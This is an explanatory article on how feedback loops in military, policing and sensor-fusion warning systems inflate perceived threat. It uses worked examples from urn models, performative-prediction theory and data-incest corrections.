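# Feedback loops in automated warning systems that inflate perceived threat

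## How a warning system can raise its own alarm

A warning system is an arrangement of people, sensors and software that estimates how likely some harmful event is and raises an alarm when the likelihood seems high. Armed forces use such systems to detect preparations for an attack, police departments to anticipate crime, and hospitals to identify patients who are about to get worse. In many of these systems, the estimate also determines where observers look next. Looking more tends to turn up more signs, and unless someone corrects for the extra observation, the estimate rises again even though the danger has not changed. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the system's output returns as an input. This type is a *collection loop*, because it runs through the collection of evidence.

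### From observation to alarm

Missile warning shows the parts of a warning system in their simplest form. In the American system, according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, satellites detect a launch within seconds and follow the missile while its engines burn, and radars track it independently once it comes over the horizon. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, weighs both sets of data against the current political situation and passes its assessment to military and political leaders. So even here, the assessment depends on what the assessors already believe about the adversary as well as on the sensor data.

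Most warning is slower than that and rests on *indicators*, observable signs that analysts treat as evidence that someone is preparing the feared event. Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook written for American intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, distinguishes indicators from *indications*. An indicator is a step that analysts might expect an adversary to take before a war, such as calling up reservists, and so put on a list of things to watch. An indication is information that the step is happening. It can take almost any form, including a photograph, a diplomatic note or the absence of something expected.

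*Tasking* means telling sensors, agents or patrols what to look for and where. *Collection effort* is the amount of looking done at a given place or for a given sign, such as patrol hours in a district or satellite passes over a naval base.

A sound estimate also accounts for the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens, before considering the particular evidence. For rare events, the base rate dominates the estimate. Suppose an enemy prepares an attack in one week out of every thousand, and a certain sign appears in 99% of those weeks but also in 5% of ordinary ones. When the sign appears, the chance that an attack is coming is only about 2%. Nearly every warning based on that sign alone would be a *false alarm*, meaning that no attack was coming.

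Unlike a weather forecaster, who can check today's forecast tomorrow, a warning analyst may never find out whether a warning was right. Grabo describes a warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. In the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, she adds that successes go unnoticed because one can rarely prove that a forecast averted the disaster. A quiet month after an alarm is therefore equally consistent with no attack having been on the way and with the alarm having deterred the attacker. An office that overestimates the danger can do so for years before any event exposes the error.

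### Four steps round the loop

The collection loop goes like this:

1. The estimate of danger rises, for a good reason or a bad one.
2. Collection shifts towards the feared event.
3. The observers find more signs of it, since they are now looking harder and in more places.
4. Analysts or software count the signs without allowing for the extra looking, and the estimate rises again.

The shift in collection is official practice. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013) is the US Department of Defense directive on how the American military organises warning. Under it, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency responds to requests to adjust collection as emerging concerns "increase in likelihood or consequence". Grabo goes further in her monograph, saying that the first duty of intelligence in an impending crisis is to make sure collectors are alert and fully at work.

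Grabo had seen the extra signs arrive herself. Once officials recognise a crisis, she writes, reports arrive in large numbers from foreign governments, the press, informants of unknown motive, helpful citizens and cranks, and analysts can at first neither confirm nor refute many of them. These reports do not always raise the estimate of the threat. Grabo also saw analysts grow suspicious of too much confirming evidence because they reasoned that an enemy who wanted surprise would not be so obvious.

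Neither source, though, contains an instruction to ignore collection effort when weighing the information collected. Each alleged case of a feedback loop needs its own evidence that collection effort was ignored, because without that step the intelligence service was only collecting a lot of information.

In software, the omission can happen without anyone deciding on it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe programs that forecast where crime will occur. The forecast determines where officers go, and what they find there becomes data for the next forecast. The paper separates *discovered incidents*, which officers find because the forecast sent them to a place, from *reported incidents*, which residents report regardless of where the police are. Only discovered incidents depend on the earlier forecast. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues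 (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, generalize this: a loop of this type exists when a model learns from new data and its past decisions affect which data arrive. Refitting the model, however often, does not create such a loop if the same data would have arrived whatever the decision.

Suppose a watch office tracks 100 indicators, each with a 5% chance of showing up in any week for a harmless reason, such as reservists going on exercise or a ministry working late on its budget. In a quiet week the office logs about 5 positives. Then something makes the staff uneasy, and they extend the list to 200. If the new indicators are about as likely as the old ones to show up for harmless reasons, the next quiet week brings about 10 positives. Nothing in the world has changed, and the share of indicators showing positive is still 5%, but a plot of the weekly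 count would show it doubling.

An alarm threshold makes this worse. Suppose the office alerts its superiors whenever it logs 8 or more positives. If the indicators vary independently, doubling the list from 100 to 200 raises the share of quiet weeks with a false alarm from about 13% to about 79%, or from one false alarm every couple of months to one most weeks.

The longer list should have reassured everyone. If real preparations for an attack would set off 30% of the indicators, a list of 200 would show about 60 positives, and the office has 10. It has checked twice as many indicators and found only the usual background, so it has better evidence of peace than before. The extra collection did harm only because the office read the number of positives as though it were a rate.

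Such mistakes don't always end in panic. Suppose the staff list 100 indicators each week, plus 10 more for every positive above the usual 5 in the week before. A chance excess of 4 positives then leads, on average, to an excess of 2 the next week and 1 the week after, and the scare fades. If they add 30 indicators per extra positive instead, the average excess grows from 4 to 6 and then to 9.

All of this takes time, since the office needs at least one round of new collection between one estimate and the next. That makes the loop chiefly a problem of what Grabo calls strategic warning, which can come weeks or months ahead, and much less one of tactical warning, when the attacking forces are already moving. A missile in flight leaves, on the War on the Rocks figures, between 8 and 35 minutes. (The two terms are less settled than they look. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, a study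 of how American intelligence officers understand warning, found little agreement on them and recommends phasing both out.)

### False alarms and neighbouring loops

A false alarm can occur without a feedback loop. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an attack that his new satellite system was showing. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), the system had registered unusual sunbeams passing through clouds as missiles. It would have done so however worried Moscow was at the time. Any bad warning can be tested by asking whether the misleading sign would have appeared if nobody had been worried beforehand. An equipment fault would still have produced it, but a collection loop would have produced fewer such signs, or none. The two can also combine, since a false alarm that frightens people may lead them to look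 harder.

Three other loops also raise perceived threat, and people easily run them together with the collection loop.

One feedback loop works through incentives. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, on RYAN, the Soviet-led programme that began in 1981 to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. By his account, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. This loop distorts what observers report even if they look no harder than before, so headquarters would still be misled if it corrected for the hours they spent looking.

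A warning system can also count the same evidence more than once. Grabo uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where the same information reaches an analyst from sources that seem independent but share an origin. For example, a rumour in one embassy reaches two allied services, each passes it on, and the analyst now has two reports of one rumour. This becomes a feedback loop when an office's own earlier warning comes back to it as someone else's report. The loop doesn't require any extra searching, so measuring search effort doesn't help. The remedy is to trace where each report came from.

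Unlike the others, the remaining loop increases the real danger. One government disperses its bombers as a precaution. Its rival sees the bombers moving and puts its own forces on alert, which the first government's observers accurately report. Pagan and colleagues classify loops as *adversarial* when the people affected by a decision respond strategically to it. Their examples concern matters such as lending rather than war, but the structure is the same. A rising estimate of the danger may then be correct, and counting indicators more carefully will not lower it, because the danger is rising too.

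Real cases probably mix these loops. Schaefer and colleagues show that the RYAN catalogue grew to 292 indicators. Nobody has published the true rate of harmless positives, but at the made-up rate of 5%, a list that long would produce about 15 in any quiet week. A collection loop was therefore possible in RYAN alongside the one Gordievsky describes.

### Why look hardest where the fear is

Observers still have to choose where to look, because no service has enough satellites, agents or hours to watch the whole world evenly, and looking in the wrong place can do enormous harm. Grabo holds that the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor in 1941 if it had used the reconnaissance it already had to search for the Japanese task force. She attributes the poor collection to a low estimate of the threat, which gave nobody a reason to send the aircraft out. This is the collection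 loop running downward, in which a low estimate leads to little searching, the searching finds nothing, and the lack of findings seems to confirm the estimate.

Warning officers also have a reason to chase dangers that they think improbable. Proctor finds that warning calls for a mindset concerned with possibilities over probabilities, in contrast to the usual analyst's search for the likeliest outcome. There is a piece of arithmetic behind this attitude, and it comes from medicine. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, asks why bodies produce so many needless defences, such as panic with nothing to fear. Suppose fleeing from a noise costs 100 calories and an encounter with a lion costs 10,000. If flight gives complete protection, it pays whenever the probability *p* of a lion satisfies

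*p* > cost of responding / cost of not responding when the danger is real = 100 / 10,000 = 1%.

If a noise has exactly a 1% chance of coming from a lion, fleeing is the right policy even though 99 in 100 such alarms are false, because being caught is so much worse than fleeing unnecessarily. Clearer noises would produce a smaller share of false alarms. Missing a nuclear attack is much worse than missing a lion, so by the same reasoning a government should tolerate a great many false alarms rather than risk missing an attack.

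The argument for tolerating false alarms is hard to fault when the response takes few resources, such as sending another satellite over a base. Putting bombers in the air takes far more and may frighten the other side into doing the same. Nesse's case does not cover this, because it assumes that the response takes few resources and does not increase the danger. The rule also takes *p* as given. If a collection loop has raised the estimate from 0.5% to 2%, the office will cross the 1% threshold for responding and believe that it is being prudent, even though the true probability is below the threshold. Tolerating false alarms is sensible only if the estimated probability is accurate, so an office that directs collection also has reason to record how much collection took place.

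### The kinds of evidence

It is harder to say how often this happens than how it could happen, and the available evidence varies widely in how much it can support. Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that a loop follows from certain assumptions and to find the point at which it runs out of control, but not to show that a particular office meets those assumptions. Archives on RYAN can show what officers were ordered to look for and what they sent back, but they are poor evidence of what the officers' leaders then believed.

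Police and hospital systems are in daily use, so their records can show whether a forecast is altering the data it later learns from, although the true rate of crime or illness is usually unknown. Experiments allow a researcher to change one factor at a time and measure its effect on judgement without putting lives at risk. The evidence on military artificial intelligence is mostly public documents and official statements. These can establish that the parts of a loop exist or are planned, but they are much less able to show how those parts behave once connected.

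## Mathematical models of collection that follows the forecast

The simplest model of a collection loop has one line. Suppose an office scores the threat it perceives as a number and updates the score each round:

perceived threat next round = *a* + *g* × perceived threat now

The equation is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real warning office. The term *a* is the score the office would reach if its estimate had no effect on its collection. The *loop gain*, *g*, is the extra perceived threat that one unit of perceived threat produces in the next round. The imaginary watch office that added 10 indicators for every extra positive had a loop gain of 0.5, because 5% of 10 indicators is half a positive. At 30 indicators per extra positive, its loop gain was 1.5.

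If *g* is below 1, the score settles at *a* / (1 − *g*), where the next score equals the current one. With *a* = 10, it settles at 20 when *g* = 0.5 and at 100 when *g* = 0.9. When *g* is exactly 1, the score rises by 10 every round without limit. When *g* is above 1, it also rises without limit, and each increase is larger than the one before.

A gain between 0 and 1 produces *amplification*. The score is too high by a fixed multiple, so it still rises and falls with the danger. If *a* falls from 10 to 5, a score of 100 eventually falls to 50. A gain of 1 or more produces a *runaway*, a loop that keeps growing or settles on one target regardless of the true level of danger. The score then climbs without limit whether *a* is 10 or 1, so a high score doesn't show that the danger is high.

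A gain of 0.9 is hard to tell from a gain of 1 in early readings. Starting from 10, the score reaches about 34 after three rounds with a gain of 0.9, and 40 with a gain of 1.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies the same equation for models repeatedly refitted on data they have influenced. He shows that two successive changes in the score are enough to calculate the gain, which is the later change divided by the earlier one. Scores of 10, 19 and 27.1 give a gain of 8.1 / 9 = 0.9, and *a* is then 19 − 0.9 × 10 = 10.

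The method works only if *a* and *g* stay constant, which is a problem for a warning office because its job is to notice when *a* changes. If the danger had risen from 10 to 12 before the third score, that score would have been 29.1. The calculation would then give a gain of 1.12, and a real rise in danger would look like runaway feedback.

### Patrols that follow the record

Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing with one officer, two areas and a tally of past incidents. Each morning the officer goes to area A or B with probability equal to that area's share of the tally. If the officer finds a crime, the tally for that area goes up by one, and the next morning's choice uses the new tally. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after the process of drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour.

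The model assumes that the tally is the only record of the past. It also assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at exactly the true rate there, and that patrols do not change that rate. For now, nothing enters the tally from the area the officer does not visit. Assuming that officers find crime at the true rate favors the forecasting system, since it rules out biased officers and badly kept records.

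Suppose first that the two areas have equal crime rates. The patrols still don't even out over time. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting tallies. If each area starts with one incident, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols. If the tallies start at 60 and 40, perhaps because the police used to favour A, A's long-run share averages 60% and usually lands within about five percentage points of that.

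So with equal rates, the loop preserves any imbalance from history and early luck, and on average it does not move patrols towards either area. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a fair coin would have learned that their rates were the same.

With unequal rates there is a push. Let a visit to A find a crime with probability 0.11 and a visit to B with probability 0.10. The paper's stated goal is that an area with a given percentage of the crime should get the same percentage of the police, so A should receive 0.11 / 0.21, or about 52.4%. Suppose A's current share of patrols is *p*. On an average day A's tally grows by 0.11*p* and B's by 0.10(1 − *p*), which makes A's share of the new entries

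0.11*p* / (0.11*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 50%, A supplies 52.4% of new entries, which is the correct share. But the new entries raise *p*, and at *p* = 60% A supplies 62.3% of them. At 90% it supplies 90.8%. A's share of new entries is always above its current share, so its current share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the area with the higher rate ends up with every patrol, however small the difference. Their example also uses rates of 10% and 11%. The proof uses a theorem by Henrik Renlund, under which the long-run share must solve a quadratic equation. For these rates the equation is 0.01*x*(1 − *x*) = 0, which has solutions 0 and 1, and only 1 is stable.

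The theorem gives the eventual shares but not how quickly they are reached, and with rates this close, convergence is extremely slow. According to *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024), the colours in an urn of this kind can be treated as growing independently, each at its own rate. A's tally therefore grows 10% faster than B's in proportional terms. Starting from 100 incidents each, and ignoring chance, A's share takes about 134,000 visits to rise from 50% to 60%. That is around 370 years for one officer making one visit a day, or nearly four years for a hundred officers. Anyone who audited such a department after six months would probably not notice the shift.

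Patrols converge on one area faster when incident rates differ more between areas and when old incidents are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and starting tallies of 609 and 379. They gave each old incident a 1% chance of being deleted each day, which kept the tallies small and made each new discovery count for more. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the busier area, which should have received 56.7% of patrols based on its share of incidents.

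### What reports from residents change

Incidents that residents report can enter the tally from both areas every day. In the one-line model, these incidents correspond to *a*, the part of the input that does not depend on the current estimate. For a military warning office, the counterpart would be information that arrives regardless of what the office is looking for, such as a publicly announced mobilisation.

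Let reports carry a weight *w* in the tally and discoveries a weight of 1 − *w*, and let residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. If A's share of patrols is *x*, then on an average day A's tally grows by 0.11 × (*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*) and B's by 0.10 × (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)). The patrols settle where A's share of this growth equals *x*. With the rates used above, the results are:

| Weight on reports | Long-run share of patrols sent to A |
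|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52.4% (the true share) |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the runaway, because B keeps adding to the tally on days when nobody visits it. Some amplification remains at any weight below 100%, since A still gets extra discoveries from its extra patrols. This agrees with the general result of Ensign and colleagues, that reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it. (The formula in their paper is for the case where B has the higher rate. When A has it, as here, the stable answer is the other root of the same equation.)

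The remaining error depends on how much crime rates differ between areas. At the Oakland rates, giving reports and discoveries equal weight sends about 60% of patrols to the busier area instead of 56.7%. The paper concludes that feedback matters much less when crime rates are similar. This is true when the tally includes reports, but without them any difference in crime rates eventually sends every patrol to one area.

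The results in the table also depend on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of police presence. Ensign and colleagues suspect this assumption makes their results look better than they should. If residents report more crime when they see more officers, reports are also partly a product of the feedback loop.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

The uncorrected tally goes wrong because the chance of adding an incident in A is *p* × 0.11 when it should be proportional to 0.11 alone. The unwanted factor is *p*, the chance that the officer was there to see it. Ensign and colleagues cancel it by throwing away some of the discoveries. After each discovery, the office draws at random from the tally again, and keeps the new incident only if the draw comes up with the *other* area. A discovery in A therefore survives with probability 1 − *p*, and a discovery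 in B with probability *p*. The chances of a new entry on any day become

for A: *p* × 0.11 × (1 − *p*)

for B: (1 − *p*) × 0.10 × *p*.

Both contain the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels in their ratio. New entries therefore arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 regardless of where patrols go, so A supplies 11 of every 21 on average. As entries accumulate, the starting tallies matter less, and A's share converges to 52.4%.

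Suppose 90% of patrols now go to A. In 1,000 days the officer visits A 900 times and finds about 99 crimes, and visits B 100 times and finds about 10. A then accounts for 91% of the crimes in the raw record. Keeping a tenth of A's discoveries and nine-tenths of B's leaves 9.9 and 9.0 crimes, which lowers A's share to 52.4%.

This method wastes data, because the office discards 90 of 109 genuine discoveries. It could instead keep every discovery and weight each by one over the chance of a patrol being there. Ensign and colleagues identify this as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard technique from survey statistics. Either method can remove the bias from uneven collection, but the estimate for B will still be imprecise because it rests on only about 10 discoveries.

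Reports need no thinning, because they come in wherever the officer is. If the office thins its discoveries and adds every report at its usual weight, both kinds of incident enter in the ratio 11 to 10. (The paper also raises the weight of reports from the unvisited area, which this calculation does not require.)

In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the true shares. Ensign and colleagues then applied the same filter to the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, without altering the algorithm. Without the filter, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share; with it, they fluctuated noisily around that share.

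### Directed search and honest accounting

The correction works because the urn model's error comes from omitting the number of visits, not from sending patrols where the tally pointed. In the lopsided example, an analyst could divide 99 finds by 900 visits and 10 finds by 100 visits to get the correct rates, 0.11 and 0.10, even though the patrols were as biased as before.

*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) studies clinical trials that change course as results come in. It calls a design well-behaved if it meets two conditions. Each result must depend only on the quantity of interest and the current choice of what to observe, not on earlier choices or results. Each choice may depend on everything recorded so far but must have no other connection with the quantity of interest. The likelihood, which measures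 how well each possible value of that quantity fits the data, is then the same, up to a constant, as if someone had fixed the whole plan in advance.

The urn model meets both conditions because the officer's findings depend only on the location visited and the true rate there, and the choice of location depends only on the tally. A Bayesian analyst with the full log of visits could therefore analyse these patrols as if the schedule had been fixed in advance.

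*Adaptive Geostatistical Design and Analysis for Sequential Prevalence Surveys* (2015) derives the same result for disease surveys in which the team uses early findings to decide where to go next. *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (2015) connects the argument to an older one, that an analyst can ignore why data are missing if the reasons depend only on the observed data.

An analyst can easily break the conditions without noticing. Kristensen and Parner give the example of a study that collects all its data, finds the point at which the running average was highest, and discards everything after it. Suppose an analyst watches for a sign over ten weeks and sees it in weeks 2, 3 and 7. The sign's true frequency in the log is 30%, but the running average peaked in week 3, so an analyst who filed only the first three weeks would report 67%. The records for those three weeks are genuine,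 but the choice of where to stop depended on later weeks that the reader of the file never sees.

When estimates are simple averages, a study that may stop early because its results look strong will, on average, overestimate the effect, and so will a search that ends once it has found enough signs. Many statisticians hold that a Bayesian analysis avoids the problem. Kristensen and Parner argue that this depends on the prior, the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data, and specifically on whether the stopping rule is connected with the quantity under study. Intelligence tasking may well have such a connection. If a headquarters orders a search because of a secret source, the order is evidence of danger, and an analyst who sees only the results of the search is missing part of the data.

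### When nobody recorded the effort

The analysis so far assumes that search effort is recorded accurately. If it isn't, the correction removes the wrong amount. Suppose A has twice as many logged patrols as B but four times as many actual patrols. The correction divides A's discoveries by two relative to B's when it should divide them by four, so A's remain overcounted by a factor of two. Discoveries then enter the record in the ratio 2.2 to 1, and A appears to have 69% of the crime. More data will not help, because each new batch contains the same error.

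The problem is worse when the unlogged effort depends on the forecast. Officers who expect trouble in A may search more thoroughly once there, but the log still records one visit. If this extra thoroughness rises in proportion to A's share of the patrols, it cancels the correction, and the corrected tally drifts towards A just as the uncorrected one did.

Without outside information, no analysis of the finds can determine whether one area has more crime or its officers looked harder. If equal numbers of visits produce 110 finds in A and 100 in B, the record fits both 10% more crime in A and officers looking 10% harder there. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solutions might stop working if discovered and reported incidents do not track the true rates.

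Collection effort is easier to measure for patrols because a supervisor can count visits. An intelligence officer who reads the same newspaper more suspiciously than last year has also increased the collection effort, but a log would not normally show the change. Randomly assigning some of the collection helps with the choice of target, but an anxious observer will still examine each target just as thoroughly.

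### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the urn model, the forecast changes only what the police know, not the crime itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a wider class of loops, in which deploying a forecast changes, through any mechanism, the data later used to judge it. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A crime forecast may bring patrols that deter the crime.

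In this framework, θ stands for a forecasting model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model. *Retraining* means refitting the model on the newest data, which its own outputs may have changed. Each round, the modeller picks the settings with the smallest average error on the data produced under the previous model. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

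Whether retraining settles down depends on three quantities:

- **ε, the sensitivity of the data.** This is the most that the distribution can shift when the settings shift by one unit. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as though each were a heap of soil.
- **β, the smoothness of the error measure.** This limits how fast the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change.
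- **γ, the strength of its curvature.** This sets a minimum on how sharply the error bends upwards as the settings move away from the best ones.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β, or equivalently εβ / γ < 1.

Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. By the paper's bound, reducing the distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes at most about 10 rounds when the ratio is 0.5, and about 47 when it is 0.9.

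One of their examples reduces exactly to the one-line model. A forecaster predicts the toss of a coin with an underlying bias of strength μ, and the forecast adds to that bias with strength ε. If last round's forecast was θ, the best new forecast is μ + εθ. Retraining therefore settles at μ / (1 − ε), which is *a* / (1 − *g*) with different letters.

Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the conditions fails, in some cases retraining never converges. A system past the threshold will not necessarily run away, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

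Retraining can also fail by oscillating. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so repeated retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A deterrent can create the same pattern. When the office predicts a raid, guards deploy and no raid occurs. The office then predicts no raid, the guards go home, and a raid follows.

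### Stable is not the same as true

A stable forecast can still be unsound, as the urn model shows. Once every patrol goes to A, every discovery happens in A, and the forecast that the next discovery will be in A is correct every time. The system has settled and fits its own data perfectly, but it has still run away in the sense used here, because it would have settled in the same place whether A had 1% more crime than B or ten times as much.

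The literature on retraining uses the word "runaway" more narrowly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that stability prevents a runaway loop because the modeller no longer has a reason to keep changing the model. But a model can stop changing while its predictions are still far from the truth.

Optimising for accuracy does not solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data it produces. In the coin example the optimal setting is μ / (1 − 2ε), which is further from the underlying bias than the stable setting. If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the stable setting is about 0.14 and the optimal one is 0.25. The larger setting makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a warning office judged only on accuracy could improve its score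 by making the events it forecast more likely.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and can be done efficiently, however strongly the predictions affect the outcome. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

A stable model is easier to recognise than an optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that one can check that a model is stable by refitting it on the data it produced, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing what data every alternative model would have produced. A warning office is in much the same position, because it can see what its own tasking turned up but not what other tasking would have.

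### Loops with a strong influence

The 2020 theorem applies to forecasts that weakly influence their data, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 deals with strong influence. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method.

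Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by not requiring a single model. They use *no-regret* learning methods, whose average error over time is no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If the forecaster picks at random among all the models such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more stable with more rounds. The result needs no assumption about how people respond to the forecasts.

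In the raid example, refitting on only the latest round makes the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Refitting on the average of all rounds so far makes them converge to one half. These forecasts fluctuate much less, but they still don't estimate whether raiders will come on a given night.

Hardt takes a different approach, which is to penalise large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the one-line model becomes

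next = (*a* + *g* × now) / (1 + δ),

and the loop now settles for any positive *g* below 1 + δ. With *a* = 10 and *g* = 1.5, the score would grow forever without a penalty. A penalty of δ = 1 makes it settle at 20. That is still twice the true value, but it is proportional to the true value, so the loop has gone from runaway to amplification. Hardt calls *a* the stable signal, and shows that retraining can recover its direction however weak it is compared with the model's own influence. If a click on a website is 90% due to where the site displays an item and 10% due to the item's quality, he writes, retraining eventually settles on quality.

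Getting the direction right is enough for ranking videos and often enough for choosing which area to watch first, but an alarm with a fixed threshold needs the actual level. The ranking can also fail if the loop gain differs from place to place, which Hardt's equations allow. Without a penalty, for example, an area with a true danger of 10 and a gain of 0.5 settles at 20, while an area with a true danger of 12 and no feedback stays at 12. The less dangerous area ranks higher because the office reacts to it more.

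Hardt also lets the model change how often each kind of case appears in the data, by any amount, and finds that this alone does not change the result as long as every kind of case still appears sometimes. Looking at area A nine times as often as area B changes how much data each area supplies, but not the best estimate for either. The visit log led to the same conclusion, with the same limit, since an area nobody visits has no data to reweight.

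None of these results removes the difficulty that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to data that shift because of both the model and outside events, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) addresses how to put reliable error margins on forecasts after the loop has settled. But an adversary may begin real preparations before then, and the office cannot tell how much of the latest rise it caused itself without a record of its own collection effort.

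## Models of repeated evidence and of rivals who react to each other

A warning office can also raise its estimate of a threat without searching any harder. It may count one report several times, or it may alarm a rival into taking precautions, which then give the office something new to report.

### One report, counted five times

Grabo's "false confirmation" is a form of *double counting*, in which copies of one report, or other reports based on it, are mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose a listening post intercepts a radio message that a rival's bombers are refueling. The air force enters the report in a database, an allied service receives a copy, and a national agency mentions it in a daily summary. A newspaper prints a leak from the summary, and a program that scans the news raises an alert. A watch office that receives all five items still has only one radio intercept as evidence.

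The effect of repeated reports is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. If the base rate is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. If a report is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't, it triples the odds, and each further independent report of the same strength triples them again.

| Times counted | Odds of attack | Probability |
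|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |

The right answer here is 3%. It would be 71% if five observers had separately seen the bombers fuelling, so checking the calculation alone would not reveal the error.

In a feedback loop, the number of copies of the same evidence grows. Suppose the office sends its evidence to an ally, and the ally, which has none of its own, sends it back as an independent assessment. The office multiplies the two together, so its factor of 3 becomes 9. A second exchange raises the factor to 81, and a third to 6,561. Over the three exchanges, the estimate rises from 3% to 8%, then 45%, then 98.5%. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence doubles with each exchange, which is a loop gain of 2.

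Repetition can also push the estimate too low, as when a reassuring report is counted five times or a low base rate is counted more than once. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes a naive rule that multiplies several people's estimates together as though they were independent. Suppose two agencies start from a base rate of 1 to 99, and each receives one independent report that raises its odds to 3 to 99. The correct combination is 9 to 99, or about 8%. Multiplying the two estimates gives 9 to 9,801, or about 0.1%, because each already includes the low base rate and the rule counts it twice. Double counting inflates the perceived threat when the repeated items are alarming evidence, as they would tend to be if offices passed on frightening reports more readily than dull ones.

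Engineers who combine readings from many sensors use the terms *data incest* and *rumour propagation* for counting the same evidence more than once. It happens at *fusion nodes*, the points in a network that merge estimates from several sources. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the target-tracking software library Stone Soup, builds a two-sensor network in which one sensor's data reach the top node by two routes. The top node becomes overconfident, or biased towards the duplicated data. *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare* (McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy, 2005) traces the problem to messages that take varying times to arrive. A node can easily treat a late copy of an old estimate as a new one.

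### Removing the copies

The exact remedy is to record each item's *provenance* (where it came from) and remove whatever would otherwise count twice. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with five nodes. Nodes 3 and 4 both use the estimates from nodes 1 and 2. Node 5 adds the estimates from nodes 3 and 4, then subtracts those from nodes 1 and 2.

With odds, adding and subtracting become multiplying and dividing. Suppose two agents each send a report with a factor of 3. Two regional offices receive both reports, and each adds its own independent finding with a factor of 2, for a total of 18 per office. If headquarters multiplies the two totals, it gets 324 and an estimate of 77%. Dividing by 9 removes the second copy of the agents' reports and leaves 36, or about 27%.

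To remove repeated evidence exactly, headquarters has to know what to divide by. In the five-node example, deleting the direct link from node 2 to node 5 makes exact removal impossible. An agency would create the same problem if it withheld one agent's report to protect the agent. Headquarters could still divide by 3 for the report it had seen, but its estimate would be 52%.

*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes an automatic version of this bookkeeping called a *channel filter*, which tracks the information two nodes already share. It is straightforward to use if the network is a tree, with only one route between any two nodes, or if every node exchanges data directly with every other, but a collection of allied services, ministries and newspapers fits neither description. The paper also counts a shared model of how the target moves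 as common information. Two agencies with the same mistaken idea of how an enemy would prepare for war may therefore agree without either confirming the other.

### Combining estimates of unknown origin

When nobody can reconstruct the routes, engineers can use *covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines numerical estimates, such as two fixes on a submarine's position, without any knowledge of how far their errors are correlated. Let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be the variances of the two estimates, meaning their expected squared errors. The combined variance *P* satisfies

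1/*P* = *w*/*P*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*P*₂,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The usual rule for independent estimates is 1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂, which adds their precisions (precision is the inverse of variance). Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, so a copy adds nothing.

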